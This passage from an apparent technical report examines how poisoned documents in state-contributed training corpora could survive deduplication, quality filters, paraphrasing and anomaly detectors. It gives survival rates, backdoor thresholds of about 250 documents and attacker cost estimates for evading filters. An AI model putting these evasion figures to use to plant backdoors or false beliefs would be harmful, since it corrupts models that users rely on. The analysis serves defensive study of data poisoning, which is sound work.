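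Developers remove duplicates to save computation and reduce memorisation. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication shrank datasets by up to 19%. When a model trained on the original C4 generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Deduplication cut this rate to about a tenth.

For these purposes, it does not matter why a document is repeated. Penedo and colleagues' program keeps one document at random from each cluster of matches and deletes the rest. If a state sent 250 exact copies of a poisoned document, the program would reduce them to one, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the earlier experiment. But nobody would learn that the state had sent them, so any better-disguised poison in the same delivery would get no extra scrutiny, and the deleted copies might have helped to identify it.

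Some developers already keep part of the information an investigation would need. The pipeline for *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection covering more than 1,000 languages, keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates and records the cluster's size. The software used for *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, can instead keep all the duplicates and label each with its cluster's number and size.

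Both projects use cluster sizes to decide how often to repeat a document in training. FineWeb2 found that documents with a moderate number of copies were often better than either unique or heavily copied ones, so it repeats some of them up to ten times. Repeating a poisoned document would restore some of the influence it lost when the program deleted its copies. A laboratory using contributed text should investigate a cluster before giving it extra weight.

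To use deduplication as an ingestion check, the laboratory would have to keep the complete clusters and record each document's claimed source, its date and which passages differ between copies. Reviewers could then look for repetition that has no obvious explanation. Copies of a tax form should share most of their wording and differ in names and amounts, but the same odd sentence in court judgments, recipes and football reports would be harder to explain.

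Search tools can then show where else a suspicious passage occurs. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array to count how often any string occurs in a collection of more than a trillion tokens, taking less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) needs much less storage and can also retrieve the documents that contain the string. Both require exact matches, whereas *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allows substituted, inserted and deleted words. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media text in a public training set by looking for shared passages.

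### Honest repetition

Most repeated text in a national delivery will be innocent. Consolidated laws reprint clauses from earlier versions, forms use the same wording for everyone, and liturgy is meant to be repeated. Newspapers print the same news agency story under different headlines. Lee and colleagues found that 13.63% of the articles in RealNews, a collection of news pages, were near-duplicates. At that rate, a delivery of one million newspaper articles would contain about 136,000 near-duplicates, compared with perhaps 250 poisoned documents.

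Reviewing one document from each cluster would reduce the work, but C4 had about 1.8 million clusters of just two documents, or 5,000 for every million documents in the collection. Starting with the largest clusters would not necessarily find poison sooner, because 280 clusters had more than 5,000 documents each and a batch of 250 poisoned documents would be far down the list.

Old books and long legal texts cause further false alarms. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports that a search for repeated paragraphs in about a million scanned volumes found, among other matches, library notices about fines. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, which condenses a whole text into one fingerprint and gives similar texts similar fingerprints, produced false matches among long documents. The ROOTS team stopped using it to delete documents of more than 6,000 characters, a length that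 many statutes and judgments exceed.

In small languages, religious text can make up much of the available text. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Text that a state contributes in such a language may match the laboratory's existing text mainly because both contain scripture.

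Deleting all repeated text could also remove some of the best material. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across 96 snapshots of the web, they lost about 90% of the text in one of the oldest. They then removed duplicates within the deleted text and found that a model trained on it did better than one trained on the remaining 10%. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages, which people had little reason to copy.

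## How poison fares in existing data-cleaning pipelines

Laboratories already clean text before training on it, using a series of programs called a curation pipeline. A contributed corpus would normally go through the same pipeline as text from the web. Developers built these pipelines to improve the trained model, but they might also remove poison, which would reduce the need for a separate ingestion check. Two teams measured this in 2026 and found that a document's survival depends heavily on its format and very little on whether its content is true.

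### The usual stages

Most pipelines for web text have five stages, though the order varies:

1. Text extraction takes the main text from a web page and discards menus, advertisements and code.
2. Language identification keeps documents in the languages the developer wants.
3. Rule-based checks drop documents that have, for example, too few words, too many symbols or too much internal repetition.
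4. A learned quality classifier scores each document by its resemblance to examples the developer considers good, and the pipeline keeps the high scorers.
5. Deduplication removes copies and near-duplicates.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a recent example. The developers started with 245 billion web pages, removed exact copies to leave 97 billion documents, and sorted these by subject. Removing near-duplicates cut the general English text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. The rules then cut it to 14.9 trillion, and the classifier to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the original amount. For FineWeb, by contrast, Penedo and colleagues ran the language check and the main rules before looking for duplicates.

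The quality classifier is usually a small program, because it has to score billions of documents. *DataComp-LM* chose one that looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit, and half random web pages. *DataComp-LM* then kept the top-scoring 10% of the collection. A classifier like this can learn how a good explanation usually sounds, but it can't check whether one is correct. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a more compute-intensive option that uses two fine-tuned language models to rate each document.

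### Which detectors the pipelines include

Of the four detector families, only duplicate detectors are standard. Perplexity filters were once common. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) lists six projects that used the perplexity scores of n-gram models, beginning with CCNet. But the pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and the final DataComp-LM dataset don't use perplexity.

Pipelines occasionally use embeddings for semantic deduplication, which removes documents that are close in meaning. In *CuraWeb* (2026), this step raised the collection's average quality score only from 0.300 to 0.302, while the next filter raised it to 0.436. Semantic deduplication might remove some of a batch of closely similar poisoned articles, but like ordinary deduplication, it wouldn't alert anyone. Published pipelines don't appear to use spectral methods.

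*DataComp-LM* shows why developers drop these detectors. It compared models of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on the same web text filtered in a different way. On 22 tests, scored so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained without an extra filter averaged 27.5. Perplexity filtering raised the score to 29.0 and the small classifier raised it to 30.2, while semantic deduplication lowered it to 27.1. A developer who wants the best model would choose the classifier, but the comparison did not measure whether any of the filters caught tampering.

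### Poison planted in web comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues present HALFLIFE, a way to estimate how much poison planted on the public web reaches a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page accepts planted text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(the filters keep it)

The team applied this to comment sections and found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. Working offline to avoid affecting live websites, the researchers replaced existing comments with short poisoned questions and answers. Text extraction kept 71.9% of them. The team then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training collection, and 5.5% survived. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%.

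That is a small share of a very large number of pages, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. In the earlier backdoor experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To get that many into the final collection at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

The 5.5% is the product of three stages. The rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compared whole pages and each planted comment was on a different page.

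The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but they would have removed most of them without the poison too. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing those comments with poison. Revising the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly raise survival either. Both results make sense if the filters' decisions depended mainly on the rest of the page, since the planted text averaged fewer than 40 words. The survival rate comes from a single pipeline, and others may remove more or less.

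### When the contributor delivers the files

When a state delivers its own files, the first two factors no longer apply and only the 5.5% remains. The state doesn't need to find a page that accepts comments, and extraction cannot misclassify its text as part of a menu.

Even that figure is probably too low for a contributed corpus. More than half of the pages that passed the rules then failed the English filter, but a laboratory that had asked for text in a particular language would set the filter to accept it. Without the language stage, the survival rate would be 0.288 × 0.471, or about 13.6%. At that rate, the state would need to deliver about 1,800 poisoned documents for 250 to survive, compared with 190,000 attempts on the web.

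The remaining two stages would also be weaker obstacles. In the experiment, they evaluated ordinary web pages that the attacker had not written, many of them low-quality. A state writes or selects the whole document, so the text around the poison doesn't have to lower the document's score.

The laboratory might also have to relax its rules to keep the legitimate text. A standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text that Reflection's developers had chosen for Beam, so they wrote separate rules for each subject. Statutes, statistical tables and catalogues also differ from ordinary web prose, and any exception made for them would apply equally to poison in the same format.

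### Poison already on the web

Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages use tools that feed bad text to the companies' crawlers, the programs that download web pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of three such tools. The Poison Fountain service generates text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps, which waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages.

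Three annotators checked 322 of 2,000 responses collected from Poison Fountain by hand. Of the 164 code documents, 66.5% were defective, with errors such as real functions used incorrectly and logic that did the opposite of what it should. The pipeline that cleaned the training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub files. Of the audited code documents it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

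The audit did not cover real code, which also contains bugs, so it does not show how much worse the poisoned code was. StarCoder2's training data came from code repositories, so someone would have to upload Poison Fountain's output to one before it could enter such a dataset. Neither limitation changes the main finding that the pipeline removed almost none of the defective code. The poisoned code did well on measures a program can easily check, with 99.7% syntactic validity and fewer unresolved references to outside libraries than real code.

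For text, survival varied much more between pipelines:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Crawler traps | 0.0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0.0–2.0% |

The pipelines kept few of the unfiltered web pages, mainly because only 28% were in English. Of the pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. FineWeb's pipeline therefore removed a larger share of Poison Fountain's texts than of ordinary English pages. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals, so the errors in the texts were not the reason. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed real documentation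 at an even higher rate. Of the 27 audited texts that FineWeb's pipeline kept, 23 contained errors.

The learned classifiers scored the poison higher than real web text. DataComp-LM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The classifier therefore does not explain why only 0.1% of the poison survived the pipeline. A perplexity filter would not have helped either, because Poison Fountain's text had a lower median perplexity (31) than FineWeb's (42).

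A search for repeated errors would also fail to catch this poison, because Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request. None of the errors that the annotators confirmed appeared twice in the 2,000 responses.

Perplexity filtering works better against the crawler traps. Nepenthes builds sentences by following the word sequences in a source text, so each phrase looks plausible but the whole makes no sense. Only about 1% of the Nepenthes pages passed when Zhang and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on the extracted text, but up to 68% passed when they left in the web page's formatting code, which is highly predictable and lowered the average perplexity. These pipelines leave out perplexity filtering, which would have caught almost all of this poison if it ran after text extraction.

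The pipelines removed most of the crawler-trap text without a perplexity filter. But when the team rebuilt another crawler trap and varied the format of its pages one feature at a time, a single small change raised the share of pages that survived FineWeb's pipeline from about one in six to more than nine in ten, although the text was just as meaningless.

Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of these sources in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched two monthly crawls in the released FineWeb dataset, totaling more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. That is far too little to suggest that the tools have damaged any model, and the researchers did not train models on the tools' output.

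The researchers also tested three sets of poison from earlier studies, whose effect on models was already known. One set contained film reviews with a rare trigger word, another code, and the third examples for training an assistant to prefer some answers over others. None was written for pretraining. The survival rates of poisoned documents and their clean counterparts never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poison survived more often. When the team applied a series of separate filters, the trigger word lowered the film reviews' pass rate by 3.4 points, entirely because of the perplexity filter. The trigger had no effect on survival in the three text pipelines.

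### Rewriting the corpus

Besides filtering web text, some developers have a language model paraphrase it into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would also remove poison. They planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed all the filters, with 257 to 310 documents for each kind, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted content | Share still present after rewriting |
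|---|---|
| A passage repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Garbled characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| The trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against unnatural strings. It would have destroyed almost all of the gibberish in the 250-document experiment. It also separated most triggers from the harmful answers they were meant to produce, which should weaken a backdoor even when the answer survives.

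Paraphrasing training documents is a poor defence against planted beliefs, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the original's claims. About two-thirds of the claims survived, so an attacker could compensate by supplying about 50% more documents.

Rewriting would also remove much of what a laboratory wanted from a contributed corpus. The exact wording of a statute or a poem matters, and a model that writes poorly in a language with few speakers could introduce errors. If the laboratory rewrites some of the text, it should run its detectors on the originals first, because paraphrasing could erase the shared wording that links poisoned documents.

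### Why these stages miss false content

These stages all filter documents by their form. Rules count words and symbols, quality classifiers compare the wording with approved examples, and deduplication compares documents with one another. None of them checks a claim against another source or runs a program to see whether it works, so a false document passes if it is well written.

Developers designed these pipelines to remove spam, broken pages and repeated text, not to find an adversary. Filters can be very accurate when developers know which fault they are looking for and have examples of it. For instance, software that reads scanned pages sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself. Reflection's developers used labelled pages to build a detector for this, and it caught 99.3% of severe cases while wrongly flagging 0.06% of clean pages. A laboratory has no comparable set of examples of a state's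 poison from which to build a detector.

Checking content directly is harder. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the instructions that human annotators had used to find defects. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the annotators scored 0.92 among themselves. The models came closer to the annotators on invented functions and false facts than on faulty logic, which requires reading the whole document to detect. None of the six was among the most capable models available in late 2026, so a laboratory could probably do better, though at a much higher cost per document than with a word-counting classifier.

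Future pipelines may filter less than today's. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on samples of Common Crawl with models trained on filtered versions of those samples. One standard pipeline kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but on the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. Adding documents made of random strings did little lasting harm to the larger models. The paper estimates that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on text from one common set of filters at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs.

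Developers therefore still have good reason to filter. As computing power grows, removing gibberish may matter less for performance, but it would still matter for security, because a few hundred gibberish documents can plant a backdoor. Mohri and colleagues expect the most harmful data to be false text that looks like good text. They found little of it in a brief check of Common Crawl, which draws on millions of unrelated websites. That finding may not apply to a state's delivery, because the state chooses everything in it.

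## False alarms and the choice of a reference corpus

At a false-positive rate of 1%, almost every flag in a large corpus is wrong, and few of the detectors tested on text have achieved a much lower rate. The rate also depends on what the laboratory compares the text with, and a state that supplies a whole corpus can influence that comparison.

### One correct flag in 44,000

Suppose that 250 of one billion documents are poisoned, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 of the poisoned documents and about 10 million of the clean ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is:

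225 / (225 + 9,999,998) ≈ 0.0000225

About one flag in 44,000 is correct. Catching all 250 poisoned documents would raise that only to one in 40,000, because nearly all the flags are on clean documents. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 4.4 million.

The base-rate fallacy is the error of ignoring how rare the thing being sought is. Stefan Axelsson warned of it in 2000 for programs that detect intruders on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained, with most machine-learning detectors having false-positive rates of around 1% and only rare exceptions reaching 0.1%. At 0.1%, about one flag in 4,400 would be correct in the billion-document corpus.

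Experiments with too much poison can hide this. If 10% of the documents were poisoned, 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision for this reason, but warns that precision is also misleading when an experiment contains more attacks than real data would. It also advises researchers to discuss how much work false alarms would create.

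### Reviewing ten million documents

At two minutes per document, a person would need about 200 years of full-time work to review 10 million flagged documents. A model could do it far faster. *propella-1* (2026) presents small language models that label documents by quality, subject and other properties. They process 27 documents per second on one H100 processor, or 10 million in about 103 hours. A model able to check a document's claims might be 100 times slower, but a large laboratory could still afford it.

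Accuracy is harder to improve. Suppose the second reviewer is a model with the same error rates as the first detector but makes unrelated mistakes. About 202 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones would remain flagged, or about one correct flag in 500. A third such pass would leave about 182 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, few enough for people to read. But the models' mistakes are probably related, because every model may flag a badly scanned table or a page in dialect.

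The people at the end of this process may also miss poisoned data. In *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), people inspecting images for poison did little better than chance when the changes were small and the labels were correct. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. Text can also carry changes that a reader cannot see, such as zero-width characters or look-alike letters from another alphabet. A program can search for those, but a reader could just as easily overlook one plausible sentence in a long judgment.

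### Who loses text when the laboratory deletes everything flagged

Deleting all the flagged documents would remove only 1% of the corpus, but the losses would not fall evenly. An anomaly detector removes whatever is unusual, and in a national archive this may be the material that the laboratory cannot get elsewhere. Models can benefit from much heavier filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models trained repeatedly on small, high-quality subsets beat models trained once on larger, less filtered collections, but that filtering selected for quality, in a language with plenty of text.

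Even when the overall rate is 1%, a small part of the corpus can lose a large share of its documents. If a small language made up one million of the billion documents and the detector flagged 30% of them, the language would lose 300,000 documents, but this would add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

Ordinary cleaning filters already remove pages unevenly across subjects and regions. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected self-descriptions from 10.3 million English-language websites and tested ten filters on pages from the same sites. One widely used set of rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Removal rates varied less by region, from about 26% for northern Europe to 31% for eastern Asia. They also found that some quality classifiers in effect selected pages by subject, and that language filters could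 remove English pages from places where people mix languages.

Dialects and small languages, which scoring models handle poorly, can lose the most text to false alarms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by perplexity against Wikipedia effectively removes them, partly because language identifiers are unreliable for such text. Technical records are also at risk, because standard filtering rules would have deleted most of the technical web text that Reflection's developers wanted for Beam.

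The clearest evidence of people disagreeing with filters comes from filters designed to catch toxicity, not poisoning. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether they would remove sentences that toxicity filters had flagged. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of them. This is not a normal false-positive rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The pattern of errors is still a warning, because a blocklist of sexual terms accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

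### How many more documents an attacker must send

Filtering has some value even when the laboratory can't tell which flags are correct, provided it removes everything flagged. If an attacker needs s poisoned documents to survive and the filter's true-positive rate is t, the number to submit is:

s / (1 − t)

The table applies this to 250 surviving documents. The last column is the $10 million upper budget of one OC4 operation (the fourth level on RAND's scale) divided by the number of documents submitted.

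| True-positive rate | Documents to submit | Budget per document |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | $40,000 |
| 50% | 500 | $20,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $4,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $400 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $40 |

With a 90% filter, an attacker therefore has to send ten times as many documents on average, and with a 99% filter, a hundred times as many. If 2,500 documents went through a 90% filter, 250 would survive, give or take 15, so a cautious attacker would send about 2,800.

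A state could manage to submit even 25,000 poisoned documents. They would make up only 0.025% of a delivery of 100 million, and a $10 million budget would allow $400 to pay someone to write each one by hand. The filter would be a much stronger defence if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Getting 0.1% of a billion documents past a 99% filter would mean submitting about 100 million poisoned ones, which is the entire delivery. But Souly and colleagues found that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, which removes most of that protection.

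The formula also assumes that each poisoned document has the same independent chance of getting through, but real filters are less random. An attacker gains nothing by sending more of a kind of poison that the filter reliably catches, and needs no extra documents for a kind that the filter can't recognise.

### When extra flags expose a contributor

A contributor that sends more poison also gets more flags. The laboratory may not know which flags are correct, but it can notice that one contributor has too many.

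Suppose a detector flags each clean document with probability f, independently of the others. A group of n clean documents then produces about nf flags, with a standard deviation of √(nf(1 − f)). At f = 1%, the 225 correct flags from the first example would stand out in a small group and vanish in a large one:

| Documents in the group | Expected false flags | Standard deviation | 225 extra flags, in standard deviations |
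|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 22.6 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 7.2 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 99 | 2.3 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 995 | 0.2 |

An extra 225 flags would be indistinguishable from chance in a delivery of 100 million documents, but would more than triple the expected number in a group of 10,000. The laboratory should therefore count flags by genre, year and source as well as for the whole delivery.

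Like the spectral method, small groups help only if the poison is concentrated. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A delivery of 100 million contains 10,000 such groups, and more than 200 of them would by chance exceed their expected count by two standard deviations.

With a better filter, an attacker has to submit more poisoned documents, and more of them are flagged. To get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them, the attacker has to submit 25,000, which adds 24,750 flags. Even across the whole delivery of 100 million documents, that is about 25 standard deviations above the expected number of false alarms. With a filter that catches 90%, the attacker submits 2,500, and the 2,250 extra flags are only 2.3 standard deviations above it.

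This argument assumes that the laboratory knows the correct value of f for each group, which is its weakest part. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues set an embedding detector to flag 1% of one clean fine-tuning dataset. It flagged 3.4% of another clean dataset that had a different purpose. In a group of 10,000 documents, that would mean 340 flags instead of 100, an excess of 24 standard deviations with no poison present. A word-frequency detector set to the same target flagged none of the second dataset, so a real excess could have gone unnoticed.

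Even moderate variation between honest groups makes an excess of flags less significant. If their true rates differed with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the expected count in a group of 10,000 would be 100, with a standard deviation of 51. The excess of 225 flags would then be only 4.4 standard deviations. An excess is a good reason to examine a group closely but poor grounds for accusing a partner state. The laboratory first has to rule out that the contributor's tax records are simply unlike everyone else's.

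### The delivery as its own reference

The laboratory needs comparison text to estimate f or to decide what counts as an outlier. The most convenient choice is the delivery itself. It has the right language, period and genres, so ordinary local features don't cause false alarms.

*FineWeb2* shows why developers like local standards. Its language identifier gives each document a confidence score, and the best threshold for keeping documents was above 0.8 in Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 in Swahili. Its developers therefore set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, within fixed limits. This is much fairer than using a single threshold for every language. But if one state supplies nearly all the text in a language, that state also determines the median used to set the threshold.

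Outlier tests assume that an attacker controls only a few documents in a mostly clean dataset. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured what happens when the attacker can also influence the reference data. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, after removing images too far from the average for their label. When the filter used the true averages, they calculated that poison equal to 30% of the clean data could raise the error rate to about 7% at most. When the filter calculated its averages from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error rate to 40%.

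When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, the filter still worked with averages computed from that same data. This gives little reassurance about a contributed corpus, because the state chooses all the documents. The 250 poisoned documents would hardly move any average, but the state could also supply millions of accurate articles selected to make the poison look typical. For example, if nearly every article about pears praises one valley, the detector will flag an article that prefers a neighboring valley.

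### Other contributors' text

Comparing a delivery with those of other states removes much of this control, because one state can't easily change what the others send. If five states contribute Spanish legal texts, a phrase that is common in one delivery and absent from the other four is worth checking.

The method needs at least two states to contribute text in the same language, and in many languages only one will. If two contribute, a difference between them doesn't show which one's text has been manipulated. States may also coordinate or reprint the same news agency's reports, in which case their contributions amount to a single source.

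Honest collections differ considerably even within a language. *propella-1* compared German text from several sources and rated 21.4% of documents in FinePDFs, a collection of PDF files, as excellent, against 2.4% in FineWeb2. It also found that the mixture of content differed across text in six languages processed by the same pipeline, and attributed the differences mostly to the languages' presence on the web. A detector trained on one of these collections would flag many honest documents in another.

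### Independently collected text

The strongest reference corpus is text that the laboratory collected itself, preferably before the state knew it would be contributing data. Old library books and archived newspapers would be hard to poison retrospectively. However, screening against them alone would flag new laws, officials and spellings as suspicious, so the laboratory would need recent material as well. In small languages, recent web text may already contain a lot of state media.

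A filter can fail even when its reference corpus is independent of the contributed data. In Steinhardt and colleagues' test on film reviews, 3% poison raised a classifier's error rate from 12% to 23%, although the filter used the true averages. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features of text, which make it easier for an attacker to hide poison.

A reference also has to be very clean. Zeng and colleagues tested an image detector that learns from 100 reference images. It caught 99.95% of the poison when the reference set was clean, but only 3.11% when the set contained a single poisoned image. Four other defences also got worse when their reference sets contained bad examples, though some tolerated more than others. Zeng and colleagues' own method tries to extract a clean subset from suspect data by looking for a part that predicts the rest badly. In a wide range of image tests,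 it found subsets with no poison, but it relies on poison differing measurably from clean data.

Verifying documents by hand takes more work with every document added. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a defender with enough trusted data could train on that data alone, but a laboratory invites contributions because it doesn't have enough trusted data.

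Han and colleagues used a small set of verified examples, some clean and some known to be poisoned. Their detector compares each new image with both kinds. In tests of attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Known poison would be hard to obtain for screening data delivered by a state. Researchers can make their own, but the state's poison might not resemble it.

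### What an honest majority buys

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) analyzed how well a learner can do a simple task, estimating how often each word occurs, when some of its sources are dishonest. Each source supplies a batch of k words. A share ε of the sources may send anything, even after seeing the honest batches. Each honest source draws its words from a distribution within a distance η of the true one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in word frequencies.

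Their best algorithm has an error of order η + ε/√k. The second term is small when batches are large, because random variation in an honest source's word frequencies shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. A dishonest source that strays much further than this stands out from the majority, and one that stays within that range can shift the combined estimate only slightly. Once half the sources are dishonest, the task becomes impossible because the learner can't tell which half is describing the real distribution.

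*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from counting words to training models. It defines the distance between two sources as the largest difference between any model's average errors on them. The algorithm keeps a source if it is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the kept sources together. If most sources are honest, any kept source must be close to at least one honest source, so including it can't do much harm.

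Suppose N sources each supply m examples, and a share α of the sources is corrupt. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the trained model's error exceeds the best possible by about:

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m

With 20 contributors, two of them corrupt, and a million examples each, this comes to about 0.0003, compared with 0.001 for training on a single honest source. Pooling data is therefore worthwhile even with some dishonest contributors, but the laboratory has to keep track of who sent what. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if all the data is merged first, as is usual in pretraining, no method designed for a single dataset can be robust.

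This guarantee covers average error, which is the wrong measure for a backdoor. If errors are scored between 0 and 1, replacing 250 of a million examples can change a model's average error on that source by at most 0.00025. Ordinary sampling variation is around 0.001, so the source would still pass as trustworthy. The trained model could also meet the guarantee while containing a backdoor, because the trigger rarely appears in ordinary text.

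### Why national differences weaken the guarantee

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant allow for differences, and their result shows the price. They prove that no algorithm can reliably achieve an error below

2η + ε/√(2k)

even with unlimited sources. Suppose 10% of the sources are dishonest and each batch contains a million words. If the honest sources are identical, the limit is about 0.00007. If they differ from the true distribution by 0.05, it rises to 0.10007, about 1,400 times higher. Larger deliveries reduce only the second term. An attacker can hide within the range of honest disagreement, however much text everyone sends.

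National corpora disagree by much more than that. In the comparison of German collections, the difference in the share of excellent documents alone implies an η of at least 0.19 for the distribution of quality ratings. The limit is then at least 0.38, which is also the smallest gap between the two collections consistent with those shares. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes users whose data come from "slightly different distributions", which might fit people typing on phones but doesn't fit a coastal state's fishing regulations and an inland state's mining law. Qiao and Valiant's algorithm is also proven to work only when fewer than one source in 900 is dishonest. A single dishonest state would break that condition, because no programme will have 900 states.

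A trusted reference can replace the honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight according to its distance from a small reference dataset. They choose the weights αᵢ that minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where dᵢ is source i's distance from the reference and mᵢ is its number of examples. The first part favours sources similar to the reference, and the second discourages relying on too few of them. The setting λ controls the balance. In tests with 59 sources of animal images, the method almost never did significantly worse than the alternatives, even when most or all of the sources were corrupt.

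Another of their experiments shows how honest data can lose influence because it differs from the reference. The task was to classify reviews of one book as positive or negative, with help from reviews of other books and of unrelated products such as USB drives. The method learned to rely less on the reviews of unrelated products, which improved its results, even though those reviews were genuine. If the reference were mostly European newspapers, the method would likewise give less weight to an honest archive of Pacific oral history, and the lower weight would not show whether the archive was dishonest or just different.

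The laboratory could train a separate model for each country, but that would defeat the purpose of sharing. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mingda Qiao for sources that cover different material but label it by the same rule. In that setting, a learner can protect a separate model for each source against dishonest contributors, but not a single model shared by all of them.

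## What an adversary gains from knowing the filters

A filter's true-positive rate depends on the attacker. One who knows the filter can choose poisoned documents that score below its threshold, though these may affect the model less than the documents the attacker would otherwise have sent. The size of that reduction is a better measure of the filter than the share of poison it catches from attackers who don't try to evade it.

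### Poisoning under a constraint

Let D be the clean training documents, P the m poisoned ones, and θ(D ∪ P) the model trained on both. If E measures how strongly the model shows the planted behaviour, the attacker's problem is:

choose P to maximise E(θ(D ∪ P)), subject to s(x) < τ for every document x in P

where s(x) is a document's anomaly score and τ is the threshold. Each additional filter adds a condition of the same kind. If the laboratory fits the detector to the delivery itself, the scores also depend on P, so the attacker can shift the boundary as well as stay inside it.

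Having to pass the filters may limit an attacker a great deal or not at all. A perplexity filter would rule out the gibberish in the 250-document experiment, but it would hardly restrict an attacker whose most effective documents are already fluent, like the biased answers that Chaudhari and colleagues tested.

An attacker may know nothing about the filters, know only their general type, know the exact filters, or know both the exact filters and which documents they rejected. Most of the evidence on how much each level of knowledge helps the attacker comes from models far simpler than a language model.

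### Spam filters and film reviews

The founding experiment is in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), by Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. They trained linear classifiers, which add up weighted word counts, to separate spam from ordinary email and positive film reviews from negative ones. The defender ran one of five outlier detectors, set to discard 5% of the examples with each label. Two measured distance from the label's average. The other three measured distance from the nearest neighbours, distance from the main directions of variation, and how badly a preliminary classifier fitted the example.

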